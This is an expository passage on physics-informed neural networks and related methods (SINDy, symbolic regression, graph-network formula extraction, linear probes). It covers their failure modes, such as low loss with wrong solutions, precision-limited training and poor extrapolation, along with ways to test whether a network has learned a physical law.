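In a physics-informed neural network (PINN), unlike in a hybrid model, the modeller supplies the whole differential equation and trains the network to solve it. Basir and Senocak (2022) write in *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* that the universal approximation theorems encouraged researchers to try this. Dissanayake and Phan-Thien pioneered the method for partial differential equations in 1994, and Raissi and colleagues later coined the name.

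### How a PINN works

Take the falling body again. Its equation is s″ = 9.8, with s = 0 and s′ = 0 at the start. The network takes the time t as input and gives the distance s as output, so the network itself stands for the solution. Training then has five steps:

1. Choose the times t₁, …, t_N at which to check the equation. These are known as collocation points, and they require no measurements.
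2. Differentiate the network. Its output is an explicit formula in t, so software can find exact derivatives with the chain rule. A neuron aσ(wt + b), for example, has the derivative awσ′(wt + b).
3. Calculate the residual at each collocation point, which here is s″(tᵢ) − 9.8.
4. Add the average squared residual to s(0)² + s′(0)², and to the average squared mismatch with any measurements. The modeller chooses how heavily each term counts.
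5. Adjust the network's weights to lower this total, and repeat.

The activation function has to be smooth. A ReLU network consists of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero between the bends and the residual there is −9.8 whatever the weights are. *On the convergence of PINNs* (Doumèche, Biau and Boyer, 2023) recommends tanh for this reason.

If the modeller entered s″ = 5 by mistake, the network would return s = 2.5t² with an equally low loss. A low loss is therefore evidence that the network has solved the equation, not that the equation is true. Adding measurements could expose the mistake, because no solution of s″ = 5 that starts from rest would fit them. But physicists have always tested equations by comparing their solutions with measurements, and the PINN's part in that test is to solve the equation.

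A basic PINN also solves only one problem. To find out how the body would fall on the Moon, the modeller changes 9.8 to 1.6 and trains again. The equation describes how the motion depends on gravity, but the trained network contains only one of its solutions. Physics-informed neural operators learn the solutions of a family of equations, but the modeller still supplies the family.

### Estimating unknown coefficients

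In the inverse use of PINNs, the modeller knows the form of the equation but not all of its constants. The equation might be s″ = a, and training adjusts a along with the network's weights. Measurements are essential because without them any value of a could satisfy the equation. For a body that starts from rest, a single exact measurement of 4.9 metres travelled after 1 second gives a = 9.8 m/s².

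This extracts a fact about the world from data, but the fact is a number in a law that the modeller had already written down. Training would return a constant acceleration even if air resistance mattered.

The unknowns also have to be identifiable. Doumèche and colleagues discuss an object slowed by friction, whose position u obeys mu″ + γu′ = 0, where m is the mass and γ is the friction coefficient. They treat m and γ as known. If both were adjustable, the motion could determine only the ratio γ/m. Training could also set both to zero, which would make the residual zero for every motion. Fixing m at its measured value removes both problems.

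Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, estimated an unknown number, λ, without any measurements. They were looking for solutions of fluid equations that become infinitely steep in a finite time. Such a solution can keep the same shape while it shrinks, and λ describes how it shrinks. Smooth solutions exist only for certain values of λ, so the researchers adjusted λ and the network together. For one solution of a simplified one-dimensional model, they found λ = 0.4703. Several of their solutions were new, so PINNs can contribute to discoveries, though the equations themselves were already known.

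### Small residuals and wrong solutions

Consider the equation u′ = 0 with u(0) = 1, whose solution is u = 1. Suppose the modeller checks the residual at t = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, and training returns

u(t) = 1 + 4/(1 + exp(−1000(t − 0.55))).

A network with a single sigmoid neuron computes this function exactly. The function's slope is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ at the checked points 0.5 and 0.6 and far smaller at the others, and its starting value is correct to more than 200 decimal places. The loss is therefore practically zero, even though the function climbs from 1 to 5 between 0.5 and 0.6 and stays there.

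Averaged over the whole interval, the squared residual is about 2,700. Doubling the steepness of the step doubles this average and makes the residuals at the checked points even smaller. Doumèche and colleagues proved that, for any set of collocation points, there are networks whose training loss approaches zero while the true average goes to infinity. They proved this for the friction equation with noisy measurements and for the flow of heat along a wire. In the heat example, the network matches the starting temperatures, and then its output drops to zero immediately. The proof extends to any equation that a locally constant function satisfies, including those for waves, electromagnetism and viscous fluids.

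These bad networks need very large weights, so one remedy is ridge regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights and biases. That sum is about 1.3 million for the step function and can be 1 for the correct constant function. Even a penalty of one millionth of the sum would add about 1.3 to the step function's loss and almost nothing to the constant function's.

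Doumèche and colleagues proved that if the penalty shrinks slowly enough as the number of points N grows, minimising the loss at the points also minimises its average over the whole region. For the equations of viscous flow and a network with two hidden layers, the penalty's strength in the theorem is N^(−1/116), which is still 0.89 with a million points. They expect smaller penalties to work in practice and suggest choosing one by checking the loss at fresh points. In the step example, 100 fresh random points would have about a 95% chance of including one with a residual above 0.001.

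A small average residual may not be enough either. Another example from Doumèche and colleagues is xu′ = 0 for x between −1 and 1, with u(1) = 1. The only smooth solution is u = 1. The function tanh(1000x) has the right value at x = 1 and a mean squared residual of only 0.0002, but it is close to −1 on almost all of the left half. It is very steep only near x = 0, where the factor x makes the residual small. A second penalty, on the size of the function and its derivatives, prevents this. For linear equations with a unique and sufficiently smooth solution, they proved that networks trained with both penalties converge to that solution as the numbers of points and neurons increase and the penalties shrink. They assumed that training finds the lowest loss.

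Sometimes the loss leaves out information that the solution depends on. *Understanding the Difficulty of Solving Cauchy Problems with PINNs* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pattern that moves to the right at speed 1. Suppose a PINN covers positions from −1 to 1 and times from 0 to 1, and the modeller supplies only the pattern at time 0. Nothing in the loss then specifies what enters from the left, so the network can output almost anything in a quarter of the region and still have zero loss. Supplying the values on the left edge solves this.

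Their other example is harder to put right. Write u_t and u_x for the rates at which u changes with time and position, and take

u_t + (u_x)² = 0, with u = 0 at the start.

One solution is u = 0. For every a > 0, the function that equals a|x| − a²t when |x| < at and zero elsewhere also satisfies the equation, except along a few creases, which do not affect the average residual. Mathematicians pick out the physical solution with an extra condition on its smoothness, but the usual PINN loss has no term for this condition.

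Residuals that are small at every instant can also produce a large error over time. The equation u′ = u − 1 with u(0) = 1 has the solution u = 1. If the residual is one millionth at all times, the error at time t is (eᵗ − 1)/1,000,000, which is about 0.02 at t = 10 and 485 at t = 20.

### Training failures and repairs

In these examples the loss was low but the solution was wrong. Training also often stopped before it reached a good solution, even for simple equations. *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) studied this with the convection equation u_t + βu_x = 0, which describes a pattern that moves at speed β without changing shape. They started from sin x, so the exact solution is sin(x − βt). Their networks had four layers of 50 neurons, and they tried many learning rates and at least ten random seeds.

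The average relative error was 75% for β = 20, 90% for β = 30 and 96% for β = 40. Training the same network on a small β first, then gradually raising β, reduced the errors to 1.0%, 2.0% and 5.3%. The network had been able to represent the solution all along, so the original errors came from optimisation rather than approximation.

They also tested an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion. Training on the whole period from 0 to 1 at once gave errors between 51% and 96%. Training on successive intervals of 0.1, each starting from the solution at the end of the previous one, gave errors between 1.2% and 2.4%.

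Krishnapriyan and colleagues thought that training got stuck in local minima. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, found a simpler cause. Most deep learning uses 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. The usual optimiser for PINNs stops when its steps become smaller than 10⁻⁷, but neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are already 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Training therefore stopped because of rounding. With 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen digits, ordinary PINNs solved all four standard test problems:

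| Problem | Relative error, 32-bit | Relative error, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 69% | 0.6% |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% |
| Wave | 27% | 0.8% |
| Allen–Cahn (separation of two phases) | 97% | 1.6% |

The best evidence against the older explanation comes from a network that had already failed. When the researchers switched it to 64-bit numbers and continued training, the loss fell a little further without first rising, and the error dropped steeply. They also found that successful networks pass through a phase in which the loss is already close to zero but the error is still large, so stopping training then would leave a wrong solution despite the low loss.

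Higher precision has made PINNs far more accurate, but it does not remove the gaps between collocation points. Wang, Zhao and colleagues cite errors of about 10⁻² for PINNs on a standard fluid equation, compared with 10⁻⁷ for classical methods. For two of their singular solutions, Wang, Bennani and colleagues reached residuals of about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. They measured the largest residual on a dense grid instead of relying on the training points, and checked that each solution had the expected number of unstable directions. They stress that they designed the networks for these particular problems, not as general-purpose solvers.

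In *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) used a PINN to look for a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They converted the result into piecewise polynomials and used interval arithmetic, which keeps track of every rounding error, to bound the residual everywhere, including in the gaps between points. This bound rules out a hidden step like the one from 1 to 5. It is about 10⁻⁵ for an average of the residual and 10⁻³ for its largest value.

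They still had only an approximate solution. To show that an exact one exists nearby, they need to prove that small errors do not grow in the way they do for u′ = u − 1, and that proof is unfinished. (Ganeshram and colleagues note that large language models produced related blow-up results at about the same time, including one for the Euler equations, by other methods.)

### Predicting later times

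A PINN evaluates the equation only at its collocation points, so it can fail outside its training range, as other networks do. In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) trained PINNs on four equations from time 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. On Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid that forms steep fronts, the average error was 0.3% inside the training range and 53% outside it. The average residual rose from 0.008 to 1.2, so the network no longer approximately satisfied the equation. Once the fit inside the range was good, more neurons, more points and longer training did not improve the results outside it.

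The networks extrapolated almost perfectly on two of the four equations. In both, the solution was a fixed shape that faded over time, such as e^(−t) sin πx. The networks did badly when the shape changed too, as it does when a front steepens. The error grew exponentially after time 0.5 for all four equations, but for the two with fixed shapes it started so small that it still hardly mattered by time 1.

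Fesser and colleagues reduced a network's error on Burgers' equation outside the training range by first training it on fluids with other viscosities. The error fell by 51% when this earlier training also stopped at time 0.5, and by 82% when the earlier training continued to time 1. In the second case, however, most of the network's weights had already been fitted to the later times. Both methods made the fit inside the training range worse.

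Putting collocation points at the later times is usually an easier solution. With the right equation, a forecaster can check the residual at any time, including next week, when temperatures can't yet be measured. Extending a PINN's training range takes computing time but no new observations. This is an advantage over a network that learns from data alone, although retraining is not always practical.

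Poudel, Kadeethum and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing Neural Network Extrapolation in Thermo-Fluid Systems Using Steady-State Solutions*, built the long-term behaviour into the network. Many systems with heat or viscous flow settle into a steady state, so they wrote the solution as

u(x, t) = u_s(x) + f(t)g(x, t).

Here u_s is the steady state, f is a function that decays to zero, such as e^(−λt), and g is a network whose output stays between −1 and 1, so the prediction must approach u_s however badly g extrapolates. In a test on heat in a rod, training covered times up to 0.5 and predictions ran to time 5. A standard PINN's error kept growing, while the new design's predictions settled to the correct temperatures. The learned value of λ was 0.986, close to the true slowest decay rate of 0.987.

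The design also worked for fluid in a box with a moving lid. Training again covered times up to 0.5. At time 1.5, the largest errors in velocity were about 0.05 to 0.07, while the largest changes in velocity since time 0.5 were 0.15 to 0.19.

A three-dimensional test, with fluid cooling a solid block, also used a PINN to find the steady state. That steady state was inaccurate, so the predictions converged to the wrong temperatures. When the steady state came from a conventional simulation instead, the long-term errors were much smaller. The architecture guarantees that the prediction ends at the steady state it is given, whether or not that state is correct.

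### Penalties and built-in structure

The residual in a PINN's loss is a soft constraint, because training may leave a small violation if that improves the fit elsewhere. Krishnapriyan and colleagues warn that even a slight failure to conserve energy can make a simulated system behave in a qualitatively different way. A hard constraint is part of the network's design and holds whatever the weights are. The table compares some examples, where N is an ordinary network.

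| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Residual in the loss | Nothing exactly | Everything, within the limits of training |
| u(t) = 1 + tN(t) | u(0) = 1 | All later values |
| sin x and cos x as inputs in place of x | The solution repeats every 2π | Its shape within one period |
| Equal and opposite forces along the line between two bodies, depending only on distance | Rotating the system rotates the prediction, and total momentum stays constant | How the force varies with distance |
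| Hamiltonian network | The learned energy stays constant | Which function the learned energy is |
| Steady state plus a decaying term | The prediction ends at the supplied state | The path there |

The force design satisfies an exact symmetry, but a force of 1/r³ instead of 1/r² would satisfy it too. This fits the result of Rocha and colleagues, whose networks computed the distance first and then extrapolated well to new directions but badly to new distances.

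Hamiltonian neural networks, which Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski introduced in 2019, take a position q and a momentum p and output the Hamiltonian, or energy, H(q, p). The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations:

q′ = ∂H/∂p, p′ = −∂H/∂q.

By the chain rule, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)q′ + (∂H/∂p)p′. Substituting Hamilton's two equations makes the terms cancel, so H stays constant whatever the network's weights, apart from small errors in stepping the motion forward. Training fits q′ and p′ to data, and the modeller need not know the formula for the energy.

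However, a wrong trajectory can still conserve energy. In suitable units, a mass on a spring has true energy (q² + p²)/2 and, when released at q = 1, moves as q = cos t. If the network learns H = 1.1(q² + p²)/2, which is 10% too large everywhere, it predicts q = cos 1.1t. Both the learned energy and the true energy are constant along this path, so a test of energy conservation would not detect the error. After five full swings of the real mass, the prediction is half a swing ahead and puts the mass at the opposite end of its travel.

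Built-in structure can also be wrong for the system. A basic Hamiltonian network cannot describe a pendulum that friction brings to rest, and the steady-state design cannot describe one that swings forever. Even a correct symmetry can make training harder. Wang, Bennani and colleagues built symmetries into their networks to steer training away from trivial solutions. But Ganeshram and colleagues found that training consistently failed when they imposed a mirror symmetry along one axis, and they got good results when they let the solution travel along that axis instead.

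### What a correct equation contributes

Defenders of PINNs can fairly say that many of these problems are technical and that a correct equation provides information that data alone cannot. Infinitely many laws fit measurements of the first second of a fall. But if s″ = 9.8 holds throughout the fall and the body starts from rest, only one motion is possible, and we can calculate it without measurements.

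When some measurements are necessary, the equation can greatly reduce their number. With m = γ = 1, the friction equation is u″ + u′ = 0, and every solution has the form A + Be^(−t). Two exact measurements at different times determine A and B, and therefore the position at all times. An ordinary network would need measurements throughout the period of interest. This is a large part of the appeal of PINNs in fields where measurements are expensive.

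The benefit depends on the equation being right. Doumèche and colleagues derived a bound on a PINN's average error for linear equations with noisy data. One term in the bound is the amount by which the true motion violates the supplied equation, divided by the weight the loss gives to the data. If the weights in the loss stay fixed, more data does not reduce this term.

Suppose friction is proportional to the square of the speed, so that an object starting at speed 1 travels ln(1 + t). A modeller who assumes friction proportional to speed and matches the positions at t = 0 and t = 1 gets 1.097(1 − e^(−t)). Between those times, the formula is off by at most 0.03. At t = 10 it gives 1.10, but the object has travelled 2.40. Ten measurements from the first unit of time, each with a typical error of 0.1, would be very unlikely to reveal the mistake.

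## Checking behaviour and extracting equations

A different kind of test may reveal a mistake that ten measurements inside the training range would probably miss. In many such tests, the tester chooses the inputs and looks only at the outputs. These tests can provide evidence that the outputs are right inside or outside the training range, or that they respond correctly when a mass or force changes. They can't show which quantities the network uses internally, because different computations can produce the same outputs.

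### Testing a pendulum network

Suppose a laboratory films pendulums that swing up to 60 degrees to either side, each a weight on a light rod between 0.5 and 1.5 metres long. It trains a network to predict the angular acceleration θ″ from the angle θ, the rod's length L and the mass m. Without friction, the law is

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ,

where g = 9.8 m/s² and θ is in radians. The laboratory always hung heavier weights on longer rods, with exactly 2 kilograms for every metre. Suppose the trained network computes, to a good approximation,

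θ″ = −(19.6/m)(θ − θ³/6 + θ⁵/120).

In the laboratory's data, m is always 2L, so 19.6/m equals 9.8/L. Up to 60 degrees, the expression in brackets differs from sin θ by less than 0.0003. The tester doesn't know this formula and can only try inputs. In the table, the rod is 1 metre long and the mass is 2 kilograms unless the row gives other values. Accelerations are in radians per second squared.

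| Check | Law | Network | What the check bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data: 60° | −8.487 | −8.490 | Outputs in the training range |
| Just beyond the boundary: 70° | −9.209 | −9.217 | Outputs slightly outside the range |
| Limiting case: balanced upright, 180° | 0 | −5.14 | Outputs wherever the law holds |
| Units: mass doubled to 3 kg, rod still 0.75 m | No change | Halves | Responses to changes |
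| Symmetry: swing mirrored left to right | Sign reverses | Sign reverses | Outputs wherever the law holds |
| Symmetry: full turn added to 60° | −8.487 | −1,157 | Outputs wherever the law holds |
| Conserved quantity: energy | Constant | Constant | Outputs wherever the law holds |
| Changed parameter: rod doubled to 1.5 m, mass still 1.5 kg | Halves | No change | Responses to changes |

The held-out swings come from the same laboratory, so they also pair heavier weights with longer rods. The network passes this check easily even though it uses the wrong variable.

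A tester can often work out the right answer for a limiting case without measuring anything. A pendulum balanced upright does not tend to fall either way. The network's bracket is positive at every positive angle, so the pendulum it predicts always accelerates back towards the bottom and could never go over the top. A real one-metre pendulum goes over if it passes the bottom faster than 6.3 radians per second. Passing a single limiting case proves little, because many wrong formulas are right at one extreme. The formula −9.8θ/L, for example, is almost exact for very small swings.

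The mass check follows from units. Angular acceleration has units of 1/s², and of the quantities g, L and m, only m contains kilograms. Nothing else could cancel them, so the acceleration can't depend on the mass and must have the form (g/L)F(θ), where F is some function of the angle. This form also means that a half-metre pendulum on Mars, where g is about 3.7 m/s², swings like a 1.32-metre pendulum on Earth. This reasoning needs no new experiment, but it assumes that the list of relevant quantities is complete. In thick air, the air's density also matters, and because its units contain kilograms, the acceleration can then depend on the mass. Units also can't determine F, so checking them would not expose the polynomial.

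A network's prediction error may not reveal whether it has learned a symmetry. *Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Automatic Symmetry Detection* (2023) describes a pendulum hanging from a rolling cart, which moves the same way wherever along the track the cart starts. A network that searched for a symmetry during training found this one almost exactly, but the search didn't change how well the network fit the motion. A tester therefore has to check symmetry separately. Passing that check is still weak evidence that the network has learned a particular law, since many different forces share the pendulum's left-right symmetry.

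The pendulum network passes the energy check because its acceleration depends only on the angle once the mass is fixed. Any such rule conserves some energy, whether or not the rule is correct. Failing the check is more informative, because it can reveal an error that the test loss does not show. In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019), an ordinary network trained on a real pendulum had a lower test loss than a Hamiltonian network (2.2 against 6.0) but a much larger error in the energy (390 against 14).

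Some systems should lose energy. *Machine-Learning Non-Conservative Dynamics for New-Physics Detection* (2021) trained networks on data up to time 30 from a double pendulum with friction, then extended the predictions to time 200. An ordinary network at first predicted slightly too much energy and then wrongly held it almost constant. A network with energy conservation built in could not fit even the training data.

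Changing a parameter is the most direct test of whether a network responds as the physical system would. It can also expose an error when no single input requires extrapolation. Here, 0.75 metres, 1.5 metres and 1.5 kilograms all lie within the laboratory's limits, and only their combination is new. *Symplectic ODE-Net* (2019) reports a demanding version of this test, in which a network with Hamilton's equations built in learned how a simulated pendulum responds to torques of up to 2 units. A controller designed from the learned energy then brought the pendulum upright with torques of up to 7.5. But a successful intervention can still leave part of the law undetermined. In this case, the learned energy was wrong by a constant factor, because the training data contained no momenta and the factor has no effect on the angle.

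### How far outside the range to look

At 70 degrees, the pendulum network's error is 0.08%. If each measurement had noise equal to 1% of g/L, telling the polynomial from the sine 99% of the time would take about 3,500 measurements at 70 degrees, but only two at 120 degrees.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* tested near-boundary validation, in which the modeller fits every candidate model inside the training range and chooses the one with the lowest error on a strip just outside it. The researchers fitted candidates to 200 noisy values of sin x from −π to 0 and used 100 more values from 0 to π as the strip. Near-boundary validation chose the sine and cosine representation in all 300 trials, while cross-validation chose it in 81.3% of them.

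The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the strip was as wide as the training range and cross-validation had no access to those 100 extra measurements. All the candidates were also simple least-squares fits, not neural networks. When the researchers narrowed the strip to 5% of the training range, the method's success rate was 82% with 25 points and 90% with 100. With strips half that width or less, the method succeeded less often than cross-validation.

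The outcome depended on more than width. The researchers took the typical difference on the strip between the right candidate and its closest rival, multiplied it by the square root of the number of points, and divided it by the noise. Near-boundary validation beat cross-validation in all 71 settings where the result was 6 or more, but in only 4 of the 73 where it was below 6.

A laboratory that can't collect new data can still use the method by training on swings up to 45 degrees and testing on those from 45 to 60. But the method only ranks the listed candidates, so if all of them are wrong, it selects the least bad one. Passing the test also doesn't show that a candidate is right at angles far beyond the tested range.

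### Training many copies

A modeller can also train the same model many times from different random starting weights and compare what the copies learned. Loman and Baker did this for the unknown functions in their hybrid models, usually with 100 to 200 copies. They kept only copies that fitted the data at least as well as the true parameters did, so that differences between the functions would not merely reflect failed training. (With real data nobody knows the true parameters, so the modeller has to compare each copy with the best fit found.)

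In one model, two substances promote each other's production. When Loman and Baker simulated measurements of only one substance, the copies of the network fitted them well but learned widely different functions. With measurements of both, the functions clustered around the true one, even with more noise. Denser and more precise measurements of the first substance alone also solved the problem, so the functions had varied because the original data were too poor.

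A wide spread is direct evidence that the data don't determine the function. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because the copies share an architecture and a training method, and may all be unable to represent or reach another function that fits equally well. Loman and Baker's results include a likely example. For the substance that promotes its own production, a steeper production function can always offset a faster decay rate, yet their fits seemed to put an upper limit on the decay rate. They think the limit arose because their networks, with at most 12 hidden neurons, could not represent functions that steep.

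Copies can also share a wrong assumption. The incorrect infection formula in the simulated epidemic gave a precise but wrong recovery rate, and refitting it would have given the same rate. In the pendulum laboratory, the predictions of different copies would probably depend on mass and length to different degrees. They would then agree on every recorded swing but disagree when the tester changed only the mass, so it is best to compare copies on unusual inputs.

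### SINDy

These tests leave the learned function as a table of weights. Another approach is to look for an equation. SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, does this for systems that change over time, as *Discovering governing equations from data* (2015) describes. A typical version has four steps:

1. Record the system's variables at many times and calculate how fast each one is changing.
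2. List candidate terms, such as 1, θ, θ², θ³ and sin θ.
3. Use least squares to find the coefficients with which these terms best add up to the measured rate of change.
4. Set every coefficient below a chosen threshold to zero, fit the remaining terms again, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

The method assumes that the true equation has only a few terms. For a one-metre pendulum and a list of candidate terms that includes sin θ, it should return θ″ = −9.8 sin θ. The threshold acts as the penalty on complexity, and it can remove real physics. For example, a threshold of 0.05 would delete a friction term with a coefficient of 0.03. The method can also keep terms that barely improve the fit. On the exoplanet data, adding the star's radius and temperature to the inputs raised the number of terms in SINDy's formula from two to eight, but reduced the squared error in the training range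 by only about 1.5%.

According to *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018), SINDy can identify the equations if the data include the right variables and the list of candidate terms can express the law. When both conditions hold, the results can be excellent. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* simulated a chemical system in which one concentration, x₁, changes at the rate 0.5 − 0.1x₁ − x₁x₂ and the other, x₂, at the rate 0.5 − 0.1x₂ − x₁x₂. Using data with concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2, SINDy kept exactly three terms and remained almost perfectly accurate between 0 and 2. An ordinary network had an error of 0.5% inside the training range and 24.4% outside it.

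### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches more widely because it builds formulas instead of choosing terms from a fixed list. The user supplies the variables and the permitted operations, such as addition, division and sine. A common version imitates natural selection. It starts with random short formulas, alters and recombines the better ones, adjusts their constants, and repeats. It then returns the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity.

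One rule for choosing among these formulas compares each with the next simpler one. It divides the drop in the logarithm of the error by the increase in complexity, and selects the formula with the highest result. The table applies this rule to invented but realistic results for a one-metre pendulum, counting each number, variable and operation as one unit of complexity.

| Formula for θ″ | Complexity | Mean error | Score |
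|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1 | 4.7 | none |
| −8.8θ | 3 | 0.24 | 1.49 |
| −9.8 sin θ | 4 | 0.050 | 1.57 |
| −9.8 sin θ + 0.01θ² | 10 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

The rule rejects the last formula, whose extra term mostly fits noise, and selects the correct one, but by a narrow margin. If the user had counted a sine as two units instead of one, the score for −9.8 sin θ would fall to 0.78 and the rule would select −8.8θ from the same data.

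### Formulas from graph networks

The number of possible formulas grows so fast with the number of variables that a direct search soon becomes impractical. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, used a neural network to divide the problem into smaller ones. Suppose a law combines two unknown functions and each has a billion candidate formulas. Searching for both together would mean checking 10¹⁸ combinations. If a network learns the two functions separately, we can search for a formula for each one on its own, which leaves only two billion formulas to check.

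The researchers trained graph networks on simulations of four or eight interacting particles. One part of the network turns each pair of particles into a list of 100 numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second part turns the total into the particle's acceleration. This layout resembles the way forces add in Newtonian mechanics, but the training data contained only accelerations, not the forces between individual pairs. A penalty on large messages pushed the network towards using as few of the 100 numbers as possible. They then ran symbolic regression on the number that varied most across the messages.

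For particles joined by springs in two dimensions, the search returned

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025,

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations and r is the distance. Apart from rounding and the tiny constant, this is (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). A spring with a natural length of 1 pulls with a force proportional to r − 1 along the line between the particles, so the components of its force are proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r). The formula is a fixed mixture of these two components, which the second part of the network can separate again.

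Success depended on restricting the messages. With the penalty, a mixture of the true force components explained nearly all the variation in the spring messages and about 98% or 99% for an inverse-square attraction. Without any restriction, it explained less than 4% in every system. For electric charges, it explained less than 1% even with the penalty, but limiting each message to two or three numbers, one per dimension, raised the figure to 95% or more. Cranmer and colleagues also report that the search did not always recover the formula.

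They then tried a problem without a known answer. In a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, they looked for a formula that predicts how dense a clump's surroundings are from the masses and positions of its neighbours. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one designed by hand. To test extrapolation, they removed the densest 20% of cases and repeated the whole procedure. The search found a formula of the same form:

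| Model | Error on the training data | Error on the densest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the training data less closely than the network it came from, but did much better on the cases left out. This is good evidence that extracting a formula can remove flexibility that harms extrapolation. It is weaker evidence that the formula describes a mechanism. The formula gives nearby and heavier neighbours more influence, as expected, but it has seven fitted constants, and the researchers left its other features for later study.

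### Benchmarks and recent results

The best searches do very well on textbook laws. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that a search method that uses ideas from physics found all 100 equations in a set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while earlier public software found 71. However, *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) points out that the ranges of the variables in this set are not realistic. It also explains that in the widely used benchmark SRBench, a search counts as having found a law if the difference or ratio between its formula and the true one simplifies to a constant. By that rule, −4.9 sin θ would count as the pendulum law, even though it has half the right strength of gravity.

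Newer benchmarks deal with some of these problems. *ERBench* (2026) explains that LLM-SRBench uses new or altered equations because language models may reproduce famous ones from their training data. The latest version of SRBench, however, ranks methods by predictive accuracy, which can't distinguish a law from another formula that predicts the test data equally well. *SysBio-SR* (2026), a benchmark for biological systems, assesses how well a method predicts the system's course separately from how well it recovers the mechanism.

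Extracting equations from real data remains harder. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, observe that searching for a complete law in one step often produces long formulas without physical meaning. Their method combines smaller pieces that each have a clear meaning. It reproduced the progression from Kepler's third law to universal gravitation, and improved existing scaling laws for heat convection, flow in pipes and the effect of lasers on metal. It also found a new scaling for the aerodynamic coefficients of different aircraft. Of these results, the aircraft scaling is the most interesting test of discovery, because nobody could steer the search towards a known answer.

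### When a formula is only another good fit

A short formula can be as misleading as a network. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* gave SINDy noise-free values of sin x between −π and π and polynomial terms up to the ninth power. SINDy returned a five-term polynomial with an error of 0.0% in the training range. Between π and 3π, its error was more than 9,999%, compared with 155.9% for an ordinary network. With sin x and cos x as inputs, SINDy had an error of 0.0% in both ranges. The penalty on complexity could not prevent the failure, because SINDy can only select among formulas built from the terms it is given.

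An extracted law becomes more credible if separate datasets give the same formula with the same constants. Suppose the pendulum laboratory fits aθ + bθ³ to the acceleration of a one-metre pendulum. Swings up to 60 degrees give −9.78θ + 1.54θ³, but swings up to 120 degrees give −9.47θ + 1.27θ³. The coefficients change because the polynomial only approximates a sine function, and the best fit depends on the range of angles. Fitting a sin θ instead gives a = −9.8 for both ranges.

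The constants should also correspond to quantities that can be measured independently of the fit. For rods of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, the coefficient of sin θ is −19.6, −9.8 and −6.53. Multiplied by the length, it is −9.8 in every case, and someone can check that number by dropping a ball. The resulting law also predicts behaviour that wasn't used to fit it, including the speed at which a pendulum goes over the top. A formula that passes such a test has much stronger support than one chosen because it is short and has low error.

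Some systems may not have a short formula. Loman and Baker note that biologists often use standard formulas for reaction rates for convenience, without expecting them to describe the true mechanism. In such cases, a plotted curve from a hybrid model may be less misleading than an equation, and it doesn't require choosing candidate terms and a threshold.

An equation search also cannot separate forces when the data reflect only their total, as with the spring force and the unknown force in the oscillator that Loman and colleagues describe. SINDy could find the same total force in every recording and predict the motion correctly from every starting point, but its equation would not show how much of that force comes from the spring.

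## Checking the computation inside the network

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. Suppose a mass on a spring has an acceleration of −8 at position 2, and a network has to predict its acceleration at position 3. By Hooke's law, the acceleration is the position times a constant w. One network could calculate w = −8/2 = −4 and then −4 × 3 = −12. Another could calculate the ratio of the positions, 3/2 = 1.5, and then 1.5 × (−8) = −12. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) describe both methods in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* and point out that only the first uses w.

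Apart from its sign, w is the spring's stiffness divided by the mass. The first network therefore contains a quantity that plays the same role as a quantity in the law, which is the last of the four senses of "learning the physics". To tell the two networks apart, a researcher would have to look for w in the activations, the numbers the neurons produce for a given input. Changing w there should then change the prediction in the same way that changing the spring's stiffness would change the motion.

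### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear model fitted to read a quantity from a network's activations. If h₁, …, hₙ are the activations of one layer, the probe computes

a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ + b.

The researcher runs the trained network on many inputs where the quantity's true value is known, fits the probe's coefficients by least squares without changing the network, and tests the probe on new inputs. The coefficients define a direction in the space of activations. The usual score, R², is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the quantity's variance. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. At a score of 0.84, the probe's typical error is 40% of the quantity's standard deviation.

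A high probe score shows that a weighted sum of the activations gives the quantity, at least for inputs like those tested. The network may still not use that quantity. In the pendulum laboratory, where the mass in kilograms was always twice the length in metres, a probe could read the length perfectly from a network that used only the mass. A network could also copy the length into a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. A probe would find the length there, but setting the neuron to zero would not change any prediction.

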